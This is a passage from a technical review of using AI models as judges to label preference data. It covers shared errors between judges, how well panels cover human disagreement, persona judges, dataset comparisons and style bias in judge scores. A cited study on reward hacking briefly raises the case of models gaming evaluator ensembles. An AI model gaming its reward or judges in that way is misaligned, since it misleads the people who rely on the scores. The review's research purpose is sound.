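More correlated errors don't necessarily mean more shared errors, since stronger judges make fewer mistakes overall. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two effects. If two judges are wrong with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, both are wrong with probability

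$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two judges that are each wrong 30% of the time, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, are both wrong on 15.3% of items. For two stronger judges that are each wrong 10% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.5, the figure is 5.5%. The stronger pair produces far fewer bad labels, but its second judge disagrees with 45% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 49% in the weaker pair, so adding a second judge is no more useful in the stronger pair.

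The formula also shows why choosing judges from different developers may achieve little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models assess true and false claims, and used simple classifiers to read their verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. In Kohli's MNLI test, each of the three pairs with the most correlated errors combined models from different families. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the lowest was 0.16, between Gemini and Llama 4 Scout. A developer would do better to measure the correlations on a few hundred labelled items than to choose judges by company.

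Goel and colleagues also found that differences between the labeller and the trained model may matter. When they trained larger models on labels from smaller ones across 15 language tasks, the larger model improved more if the two had made less similar mistakes before training. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after they accounted for the gap in accuracy between the models. The labels were answers to questions with known solutions, so this is only indirect evidence about preference training.

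### When judges agree

If judges share mistakes, high agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, five open models and three doctoral students label the same 300 Chinese-language preference pairs. Any two models agreed on 90% to 96% of pairs, any two students on 77% to 80%, and a model and a student on 74% to 90%. Jin and colleagues take these figures as a sign that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences.

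The agreement between models and students supports that reading to some extent, but the agreement among models adds little, because models could agree this often either by being accurate or by making the same errors. On average, two models agreed on about 93% of pairs. If they were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each would have to be right on about 96% of pairs. But two models that are each right on only 80% would also agree on 93% if both were wrong on 16.5% and each was wrong alone on another 3.5%.

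Agreement between repeated answers from one model can be misleading too. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, sampled 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to each graduate-level science question in each run. When at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Agreement is more informative in some settings. In the SynthAVE audit, the expert found no errors in 100 items on which all 21 configurations agreed. In Kohli's MNLI test, verdicts were right 90.9% of the time when the judges were unanimous and 63.1% when they were divided. Even so, about one in eleven unanimous verdicts was wrong, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

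Jin and colleagues collected labels from several models but built their final dataset from GPT-4's labels alone. In their sample, each of the other models disagreed with GPT-4 on only 5% to 8% of pairs, so a majority vote could have changed few of GPT-4's labels, whether or not those labels were right.

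## Whether several models cover more human preferences than one

Judges that make the same mistakes are poor at catching each other's errors, but a panel could still cover more preferences than a single judge if its members disagree on the same questions that people do. To test this, researchers need items that many people have labelled, so they can compare the spread of the judges' votes with the spread of people's votes.

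### Measuring coverage

The simplest measure is the distance between the two sets of vote shares. If a share $p_l$ of the judges and a share $h_l$ of the people give label $l$, the total variation distance is

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_l |p_l - h_l|$$

The distance is 0 if the shares match and 1 if no judge gives a label that any person gave. Suppose nine judges vote 9–0 for A in the earlier example, where people split 60/40 between responses A and B. The distance is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(|1-0.6| + |0-0.4|) = 0.4$. One judge that picks A is the same distance from the human split, so the other eight add no coverage here. Nine people drawn at random from a population with this split would be unanimous about 1% of the time, and their average distance from the 60/40 split would be 0.13.

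A looser measure is the share of people who agree with at least one judge. The 9–0 vote scores 60%. A single dissenting judge would raise the score to 100%, and a few judges voting at random would usually score 100% as well. The measure can therefore show that a panel leaves out a position, but not that it represents each position fairly.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, convert the distance into a number of human labels. They use the squared distance, $E = \sum_l (p_l - h_l)^2$. The labels of $m$ randomly chosen people would have an expected squared distance of $J/m$, where $J = 1 - \sum_l h_l^2$. A panel is therefore worth

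$$\nu = \frac{J}{E}$$

human labels, with $J$ and $E$ averaged over all items in a dataset. For the 60/40 split, $J$ is 0.48. The 9–0 vote has $E = 0.32$, so it comes as close to the human split as the labels of one and a half people. Other votes on the same item would score as follows:

| Judges' votes for A and B | Distance $d$ | People whose choice a judge makes | Worth in human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
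| 1–0 | 0.40 | 60% | 1.5 |
| 9–0 | 0.40 | 60% | 1.5 |
| 8–1 | 0.29 | 100% | 2.9 |
| 6–3 | 0.07 | 100% | 54 |
| 1–8 | 0.49 | 100% | 1.0 |

Many studies score AI judges against a single pooled human label. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) tested judges on code summaries and descriptions of code changes, and found that when human raters disagree, this scoring often makes the judges seem to match or beat people.

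### Whether judges split where people do

Kohli also compared the nine judges' votes on MNLI with the full range of labels from 100 people. Entropy measures how evenly labels are spread, and is 0 when everyone agrees. The entropy of the judges' votes correlated only weakly (0.30) with the entropy of people's labels, so the judges tended to be only slightly more divided on items that divided people more.

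The panel covered human preferences worst on the items people disagreed about most. Its average distance from people was 0.27 overall, 0.19 on the third of items with the least disagreement and 0.35 on the third with the most. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because nine randomly chosen people would also miss the exact split by more on divided items.

Kohli estimates that human raters provided the equivalent of 5.79 independent votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI, compared with between two and two and a half for the AI judges on the same items. The human figures are simulated. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels from the overall distribution, treating annotators as interchangeable, rather than using a fixed group who labelled everything. Comparing ten raters with nine judges also slightly favours the humans, but by the formula for effective votes, nine such raters would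 still be worth about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9 votes, or 1.6 to 2.5 times as many as the judges. The comparison counts a minority opinion as an error, so it measures independence more than coverage.

Li and colleagues measured coverage more directly, with 32 models on the same three tasks. They also estimated how much closer an unlimited number of similar judges would come. Their curve has the form $E(m) = a + b/m$ for $m$ judges, so one can also use it to estimate the worth of smaller panels:

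| Worth in human labels | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average judge (from the curve) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Five judges (from the curve) | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 32 judges (measured) | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Unlimited judges (from the curve) | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

A panel of AI judges covers two to three times as many human preferences as a single judge, and five judges provide most of the gain. But four randomly chosen people per item would, on average, match the human split better than all 32 models.

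The choice of judges matters too. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. On four datasets, including one of toxic comments, the new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and also closer to how human votes were split. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The strongest models mostly duplicated one another's votes, so a weaker model could add more. Finding these swaps requires human labels, because diversity alone does not reliably identify them. Li and colleagues construct an example with four judges in which a standard measure of diversity rises by 14% while the squared distance from human judgments rises by 25%.

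People may disagree about these language tasks for different reasons than they disagree about tone or values, so the figures are only a rough guide to preference labels.

### Open-ended prompts

The best-known evidence that models resemble one another comes from what they write. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times each. They measured how similar the responses were using a model that turns text into vectors. Responses paired at random scored between 0.1 and 0.2, while responses from two different models to the same prompt averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared time to a river.

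Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river, but the rest included dozens of rarer comparisons. Neither study collected answers from people, so we can't tell how much more varied people's answers would be.

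Jiang and colleagues also tested how closely models' preferences match people's. They chose 50 of the prompts, made ten pairs of responses for each, and had 25 people compare every pair. Across all 500 pairs, GPT-4o's preferences correlated with people's average preference at 0.24. On the 325 pairs that people disagreed about most, the correlation was 0.03. For a reward model from the Tülu 3 project, the correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.17.

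This fall is partly due to the measure. When people are evenly divided, their average preference is close to zero on every pair, which leaves little for any judge to predict. An individual person's choices would probably correlate less well on those pairs too, but the researchers don't report that comparison. A more useful finding is that reward models often give quite different scores to two responses that people rate about equally on average. Training on those scores teaches a model to prefer one response when people on average don't. The researchers tested each judge separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether a panel would give the two responses closer scores.

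Two other studies did test panels on preferences. In *Who Judges Matters*, two people independently labelled 400 pairs, with ties allowed, and agreed on 266. A panel of models gave the same label on 57.1% of those, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common label. The panel therefore missed many preferences that the two people shared.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used an angle to measure how far AI judges' ratings were from people's, where a smaller angle means closer agreement. Averaging five judges instead of using one reduced the angle by 7.6 to 9.5 degrees. But on subjective criteria, the five-judge average was still further from the mean rating of two people than a third person's rating was, as one would expect if the judges share biases that averaging can't remove.

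### Values that models rarely express

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on a much larger scale, surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and picked the best of four responses to each. One response was Llama 3.3 70B's default answer. The researchers chose the other three to represent two opposing values and a balance between them.

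The analysis used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, to secular-rational values, such as reason and social change. The other runs from survival, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression, meaning individual autonomy. A traditional or survival response scored 0, a balanced one 0.5, and a secular or self-expressive one 1, and a person's position was the average of these scores. The researchers had 21 models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same scales.

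In every country, people's positions covered all four combinations of values, but the models' answers in English were almost all secular and self-expressive. The researchers took the models' lowest score on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both. This figure overstates how many people the models represent, because it includes people whose positions were more extreme than any model's.

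The gap affects preference data before any judge labels it. When a model wrote four responses to a prompt separately, at least one expressed traditional values 15% of the time and survival values 30% of the time, on average across models. When the model wrote all four together, with an instruction to "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

Zhang and colleagues tested how this affects training by making versions of PRISM with different responses. In one version, the responses came from 21 models, and in another, Llama 3.3 70B wrote them all and was told to vary the values they expressed. A judge based on GPT-4o then chose the response that better fitted a given value, and the researchers fine-tuned models on its choices. Models trained on the responses from 21 models hardly moved towards the chosen value and beat the original model in about half of comparisons. Those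 trained on Llama's varied responses won about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

The same judge labelled the data and graded the results, so these win rates show whether a model can learn the preference, not whether people with those values would like its answers. Still, the comparison is a strong reason to doubt that adding judges alone will broaden the range of preferences covered, since no panel can record a preference for a religious response when both responses in a pair are secular.

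### One model with several personas

In the PRISM experiment, one model judged according to different values, depending on its instructions. On 120 comparisons that the researchers had labelled by hand, it matched their labels 85.8% of the time for secular or traditional values and 78.3% of the time for self-expression or survival values. One model can therefore label comparisons according to values that models seldom express by default. If a developer can name the values that matter, giving one judge several descriptions of them may cover more preferences than using several judges without instructions.

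Representing a group of people is harder, because the model has to know what its members actually prefer. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 open models from five families. The models rated how intimate, offensive or polite 7,210 texts were on a five-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with 43,402 ratings from 971 people whose gender, age, race and education they knew. The similarity score for a model and a group was

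$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} |P_k - Q_k|$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that the model gives a rating of $k$ or lower, and $Q_k$ is the share of the group that does. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means the model and the group are at opposite ends of the scale.

Without a persona, every model was closest to college-educated people. Most were also closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones. The gap between White and Black annotators averaged 0.089 before instruction training and 0.047 afterwards. The models were almost equally close to men and women.

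Personas mostly failed to correct this. For instruction-trained models, the average effect was close to zero, but a persona tended to move ratings closer to those of people in majority groups and further from those of people in minority groups. The harm was greatest for ratings of offensiveness, and combining two traits, such as race and gender, made it worse. Larger models had the same problem.

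A model given a persona can miss disagreement within the group it is meant to represent. In one example, four men rated the offensiveness of a Reddit comment about laws restricting what women can do with their bodies at 2, 2, 3 and 3, while four women rated it at 1, 1, 3 and 5. A male persona raised Llama 70B's similarity to the men from 0.76 to 0.91. A female persona raised its similarity to the women only from 0.64 to 0.67, because the model put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" even though the women were divided. Four people are too few to represent men or women, and many of the study's group ratings rest on similarly small numbers, but the main results held when the researchers controlled for this.

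Similarly, *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reviews studies in which personas matched real groups inconsistently and didn't reliably improve predictions of individual judgments. Results may also depend on how the developer writes the persona. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) examined prompts from 47 papers and found that they differed in how they assigned the model a role and in the words they used to describe the group.

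According to the review, models describe how opinion is distributed more accurately than they imitate individual people. It may therefore be better for a developer to ask one judge what share of a group would prefer each response, and to record that share instead of a vote. The developer would still have to check the estimates against real people's preferences, especially for the groups that models represent worst.

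### A panel that predicts simulated people

In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) report results that seem to favour a panel. They had ten judges score each response in 2,000 examples from UltraFeedback, each on a different criterion, such as truthfulness, clarity or creativity. They then trained a small neural network to predict a human rating from the ten scores. They evaluated predictions by $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

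| Method | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Average of the ten judges | 0.498 |
| Neural network trained on the ten scores | 0.578 |

However, the ratings came from a language model playing 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, rather than from people. The experiment therefore shows that ten judges can predict another model's role-play, which may be a poor match for real groups. The judges also scored different criteria, so the gain may come from using ten criteria instead of one, and a single model could apply all ten.

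The results also show how averaging can make a panel look better by removing disagreement. In the main test, each rating came from one persona chosen at random, and the method was not given the persona's identity. When the researchers replaced these ratings with the average of all 14 personas, the best $R^2$ rose to 0.695. The average is easier to predict because it leaves out the differences between personas, which a test of coverage should measure.

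### Models from other countries and languages

The available evidence gives little reason to expect that adding models from other countries would reach the missing positions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had a similarity of 0.82 to another Chinese model, Qwen-Max, and 0.81 to GPT-4o. In Kohli's test, the errors of DeepSeek-V3 and the French model Mistral Large 3 had a correlation of 0.56, well above the average of 0.39. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the panel's effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93. Occhipinti and colleagues tested models from American, French and Chinese developers, and all were closest to college-educated annotators.

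Changing the language may help more. Zhang and colleagues found that models' answers in French, Italian and Portuguese also leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, but less than their English answers did. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values. A judge might also change its preferences when it reads and answers in Hindi, but the study only tested the responses that models write.

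Labels from people remain the most direct way to cover these positions. Zhang and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. The responses were written to represent diverse values. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, so the data show how opinions divide as well as which response people preferred overall.

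Training a single judge on human labels can also improve it more than adding models does. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, found that a majority vote of eight judges was less accurate than one 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared an ensemble of language models with an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on data that people had helped select. The ensemble did better on two benchmarks that mainly test correctness, while the reward model did better on most of the other, largely subjective benchmarks. Both studies measure agreement with a preferred answer, so they show that human data can teach a judge common tastes that a panel misses, but they don't show that such a judge represents minorities.

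## What comparisons of preference datasets show

Researchers can compare labelling methods by training the same model on several existing preference datasets and testing the results. These comparisons seldom show whether several judges are better than one, because the datasets also differ in many other ways.

### Why whole datasets are hard to compare

*DCRM* (2025) sorts common preference datasets by where the responses come from and how the pairs get their labels. Datasets also differ in their prompts, size and age. A newer dataset usually has both stronger models writing the responses and a stronger judge, so comparing it with an older one can't separate their effects.

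*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 datasets, and *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five. The table describes seven of these datasets.

| Dataset | Response writers | Source of the labels | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 17 models | GPT-4 | about 64,000 prompts |
| Nectar | Language models | AI | 180,099 examples |
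| Chatbot Arena, 2024 data | Language models | Visitors to a public website | 34,269 examples |
| HelpSteer2 | Language models | More than 1,000 people | 10,681 prompts |
| Tülu 3 mix | 22 outside models and the model being trained | GPT-4o for most pairs | about 272,000 pairs |
| ORPO mix | Taken from several older datasets | Taken from several older datasets | 44,218 pairs |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Working programs and copies with bugs added | No judge, since the buggy copy is always rejected | over 55,000 pairs |

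The Tülu 3 mix differs from UltraFeedback in its prompts, writers and judge, and is about four times larger. The two also overlap, because the Tülu 3 mix reuses prompts from UltraFeedback. The ORPO mix combines labels from several sources, but each pair has only one label, so it can't show what happens when several judges label the same pair.

### A ranking of 14 datasets

Ivison and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on each dataset with DPO and tested it on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The table gives some of the results.

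| Preference data | Source of the labels | Examples | Average | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 56.8 | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| UltraFeedback, mean of separate scores | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 | 91.9 | 52.8 |
| UltraFeedback, one overall score | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 60.3 | 92.1 | 51.1 |
| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 59.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 |
| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic | People | 158,530 | 58.1 | 93.1 | 45.4 |
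| HelpSteer, first version | People | 9,270 | 58.0 | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| StackExchange | Votes on a question-and-answer site | 500,000 | 57.8 | 92.6 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 data | People | 34,269 | 51.5 | 58.1 | 50.7 |

Size doesn't explain UltraFeedback's lead. When the researchers cut Nectar to UltraFeedback's size, Nectar's average fell to 58.4. The two UltraFeedback rows come closest to a controlled comparison, since they have the same prompts, responses and judge. Averaging GPT-4's separate scores for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness gave 0.7 points more than using its single overall score.

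Chatbot Arena had a broad group of labellers and came last, entirely because of safety. The model trained on its 2024 data followed instructions better than before but scored 34 points lower on safety. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. The result shows a drawback of broad coverage, which may add preferences that a developer doesn't want a model to learn. It doesn't isolate the effect of diversity among labellers, because the site's users also wrote the prompts.

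### Stronger and weaker response writers

To find out why UltraFeedback did so well, Ivison and colleagues sorted the 17 models that wrote its responses into three groups by their average score from GPT-4. These averages ranged from 4.50 for GPT-4 itself to 2.57 for Falcon 40B. They then built a 10,000-prompt dataset from each group's responses alone. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a random lower-scoring response as the rejected one.

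The model trained on responses from the strongest models averaged 57.3, the one trained on responses from the middle group averaged 58.1, and the one trained on responses from the weakest averaged 57.5. Ivison and colleagues infer that GPT-4's choices between responses matter more than the strength of the models that generated them.

The experiment supports the claim about writers better than the claim about the judge, because GPT-4 labelled all three datasets. Tülu 3's developers later compared different judges, also with 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the average scores differed by 0.7 points. That is about the same as the 0.8-point difference between the groups of writers here. The two experiments used different starting models and benchmarks, but comparing them gives no sign that the judge matters more than the writers.

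All three groups also produced small gains of 0.5 to 1.3 points over no preference training, compared with 4.2 points for the whole dataset. The whole dataset is six times larger, but it also pairs strong writers with weak ones, which creates larger quality gaps between responses. Grouping the writers by strength removed most of those gaps, so the result doesn't contradict the evidence that they matter.

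Two other subsets provide a rough check. Each has about 10,000 prompts from a single source and responses from all 17 writers. They scored 58.1 and 58.6, on average 0.7 points higher than the three groups. That difference could come from mixing strong and weak writers or from the prompts.

### A reward model trained on varied labels

The same paper tested whether labels from more varied sources make a better reward model. One 13-billion-parameter reward model was trained on UltraFeedback alone, and another on about 260,000 pairs from six datasets, with labels from people, AI judges and website votes. On RewardBench, the first scored 61.0 and the second 79.8.

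Ivison and colleagues then used each reward model to train Tülu 2 with reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback's prompts. The model trained with the UltraFeedback reward model averaged 62.2, and the one trained with the mixed reward model averaged 61.6. With 70-billion-parameter reward models, the averages were 62.8 and 61.8.

The UltraFeedback reward model had an advantage because it had been trained on the prompts used in this stage. But it still led by about a point at both sizes when the researchers replaced many of those prompts with mathematics and coding prompts. The averages again combine gains on some tests with losses on others. The larger mixed reward model produced a higher chat score on AlpacaEval 2 (31.6 against 26.7) but a lower score on grade-school mathematics (51.5 against 58.0).

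The six datasets covered different items, so the mixed reward model didn't learn from several verdicts on the same pair. Even so, the result agrees with AIR's finding that a higher RewardBench score needn't lead to a better model after training.

### Tülu 3's data experiments

Tülu 3's developers ran several experiments to decide what else to put in their preference data, including one that compared new prompts with repeated ones. Each UltraFeedback prompt has four responses, which can form up to six pairs, so they could expand the dataset from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 without adding prompts. The model trained on the larger dataset did no better on average, and slightly worse on tests of reading, mathematics and chat. Adding new prompts improved the results, and prompts that the model hadn't seen in the earlier imitation stage worked slightly better than prompts it had seen.

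For about the same price, a developer can have five judges label one set of prompts or one judge label five times as many. A fair test of a panel should therefore give the single judge more prompts. The experiment with repeated prompts doesn't show which option is better, because its extra pairs reused responses that GPT-4 had already scored, whereas labels from a second judge would have added new information.

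The researchers also found that training worked better when some responses came from the model being trained. In their first large batch, about 19,000 pairs included such a response and about 97,000 came entirely from other models. According to *DCRM*, one project succeeded with a related method, taking every rejected response from the model's starting version, but another reported poor results with this kind of data.

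Another experiment kept the prompts from UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref but used new responses and labels from the researchers' own pipeline. The new versions gave better results than the originals. For HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a single AI judge, GPT-4o, replaced many human annotators. But newer models also wrote the responses, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from each change.

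Adding more sources of prompts didn't always help. The researchers tried three sets of prompts written for invented personas, one each for instruction following, mathematics and coding. Only the instruction-following set raised the average. The other two didn't improve even the skills they targeted. The final mix beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.3 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers suspect that the larger model gained more because it was stronger than most of the models that wrote UltraFeedback's responses.

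### A reward model as a second judge

Djuhera and colleagues compared their five datasets using the same training settings. Their two main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both already fine-tuned to imitate Tülu 3's example answers. They tested the trained models on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, common sense, instruction following, mathematics and coding.

They also had a reward model called FsfairX score both responses in every pair. In four of the datasets, it preferred the chosen response only 70% to 80% of the time. It agreed more often in Code-Preference-Pairs, where a bug makes the worse response easier to spot. The researchers then trained models on only the pairs where FsfairX agreed with the label:

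| Preference data | Llama, all pairs | Llama, agreed pairs | Qwen, all pairs | Qwen, agreed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.09 | | 56.55 | |
| Tülu 3 mix | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
| ORPO mix | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

The Tülu 3 mix ranked first among the unfiltered datasets, but it is also about 25 times larger than HelpSteer2, which may partly explain its rank. Code-Preference-Pairs barely changed Llama's average because it raised one coding score from 57.9 to 70.7 and lowered a science score from 55.0 to 45.1, so ranking datasets by their averages can hide large changes in individual scores.

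The effect of filtering is more informative because it compares each dataset with a smaller version of itself. Dropping the disputed pairs helped in all ten cases, by 0.46 to 1.54 points. Although the researchers don't describe it this way, the filter keeps only the labels on which two judges agree, the original labeller and the reward model. This is the best evidence from these comparisons that adding a second judge helps.

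However, Djuhera and colleagues treat many of the disputed labels as mistakes, when the reward model, FsfairX, may have been wrong or people may have disagreed about those pairs too. FsfairX was also trained partly on UltraFeedback, so its judgements aren't independent of GPT-4's. And the researchers didn't try reversing the disputed labels. If that had worked better than dropping the pairs, it would have shown that the reward model was the better judge and that its labels alone were enough.

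A test on HelpSteer3, a newer dataset with human labels, gives some evidence against another possible explanation, that the filter worked by removing near-ties. Keeping only pairs with a large difference in reward lowered Llama's average from 51.53 to 50.45, while keeping all the pairs on which the reward model agreed with people raised it to 52.25. Qwen showed the same pattern. But selecting for large differences kept only the top 40% of pairs, so the loss may come partly from having less data.

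### Mixing sources or filtering them

Djuhera and colleagues went on to build a new dataset, UltraMix, from all five:

1. Llama 3.3 70B rated the quality and difficulty of each prompt and identified the type of task. The researchers kept pairs with good prompts that weren't very easy, provided that the reward model agreed with the label.
2. They dropped the pairs whose chosen response scored in the bottom quarter of its dataset. For Code-Preference-Pairs, they kept only the top fifth, to avoid too much code.
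3. They removed duplicate prompts, which left 170,000 pairs.
4. They added 17,000 pairs, mainly to strengthen mathematics and coding, and then 3,000 on reasoning and requests for information, with slightly weaker prompts but high-scoring responses.

The result is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 mix, but it gave better averages on all eight models the researchers tried, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. They also tested versions with parts of the recipe missing:

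| Preference data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 mix | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| Tülu 3 mix, reward filter only | 54.94 | 60.48 |
| Five datasets, reward filter only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Five datasets, prompt-quality filter only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| Five datasets, without the reward filter | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| Five datasets, without the added pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| Full UltraMix | 56.04 | 62.05 |

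Mixing sources doesn't seem to explain the gains. Without the reward filter, the mixture did worse than the Tülu 3 mix alone. When both were filtered only by reward, the five datasets together scored about three points lower than the Tülu 3 mix, perhaps because the combined data contained too much code. Also, 81% of UltraMix comes from the Tülu 3 mix, and Djuhera and colleagues describe their method as a rigorous filtering of that dataset.

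The reward filter explains only part of UltraMix's gain. Applied to the Tülu 3 mix alone, it produced a little under half of the gain for Llama and 37% for Qwen. The rest came from choosing better prompts, balancing the tasks, adding pairs from the other four datasets, or some combination. Applying the full recipe to the Tülu 3 mix alone would have separated the effect of adding datasets from the effect of selecting pairs, but the researchers don't report that test.

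Either way, the filter uses a single reward model to select which labels from the other sources to keep, so it could remove minority preferences along with errors, as RE-PO could. Filtering can therefore reduce the range of preferences that a mixture of five datasets covers.

### Tests that rely on one AI judge

Many popular tests of the trained models use one AI judge to compare answers, which may make a comparison of datasets unfair. In the ranking by Ivison and colleagues, two of the three instruction-following benchmarks were versions of AlpacaEval, whose usual judge is a GPT-4 model. That could favour UltraFeedback, since GPT-4 also labelled it. UltraFeedback still comes first without the instruction-following category, but its lead over Nectar shrinks from 1.8 points to 1.1.

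In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) examined what AI judges reward. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts in which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4. Across eight leading models, the benchmark's scores correlated at 0.81 with human votes on Chatbot Arena, but only at 0.40 and 0.51 with two collections of tests that have fixed answers.

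Four judges, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, then rated answers on five criteria and overall. The table shows how closely the scores on each criterion followed the overall score across the models judged.

| Criterion | Average correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Better models tend to improve on several criteria together, so these correlations don't prove that style determines the verdict. In a second, more direct test, the researchers altered the answers of one high-scoring model and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing an important fact in each answer reduced the score by 13%, compressing the answers reduced it by 63%, and making them sarcastic reduced it by 96%. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because one wrong fact is a smaller change than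 a new tone throughout, but most developers would consider a false answer worse than a short one.

A panel of these four judges wouldn't remove this bias, because style followed the overall score almost perfectly for every one of them.

The bias can change how effective a dataset appears. Feuer and colleagues took three versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained to imitate a different set of example answers, and trained them further on UltraFeedback with DPO. They tested the models on Arena-Hard-Auto and SOS-Bench, their own collection of 19 benchmarks with fixed answers. The table shows the changes in points.

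| Earlier training data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

The AI judge's scores rose much more than the other scores. World knowledge fell in all three cases, and the changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. Judged by Arena-Hard-Auto alone, UltraFeedback would look like a large improvement for every model, but only the Magpie version became much safer.

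Tests with fixed answers avoid this bias but leave out much of what preference labels are meant to improve. None of the 14 benchmarks that Djuhera and colleagues used measures safety or how much people like the answers.

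## Training on consensus labels compared with single-judge labels

In a few recent experiments, researchers trained the same model once on labels from one judge and once on labels from several. This isolates the effect of extra judges better than comparing existing datasets can.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test changes only the source of the labels and keeps the prompts, responses, number of pairs, starting model and training method the same. This is hard with consensus labels because leaving out pairs the judges disagree on shrinks the dataset and changes which prompts remain. Researchers can cut the single judge's dataset to the same size, but the two datasets will still contain different pairs.

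*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) lists further requirements for a closely related experiment. Both versions should use the same number of judge calls, and researchers should check that a difference in response length doesn't explain the result. The final test should share as little as possible with the judges that made the labels. They should also repeat the whole training from several random seeds, because a thousand test answers from one trained model still come from a single training run.

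### Donkey: pairs of two good answers

Yin and Shi (2026) report the most direct comparison of consensus and single-judge labels in *From Individual to Common*. Their dataset, Donkey, has 10,000 prompts with no checkable answer, such as requests for creative writing. A small model, Gemma 2 9B, wrote the prompts. A strong model, GPT-4o, answered each one twice, so the two responses differ only by chance.

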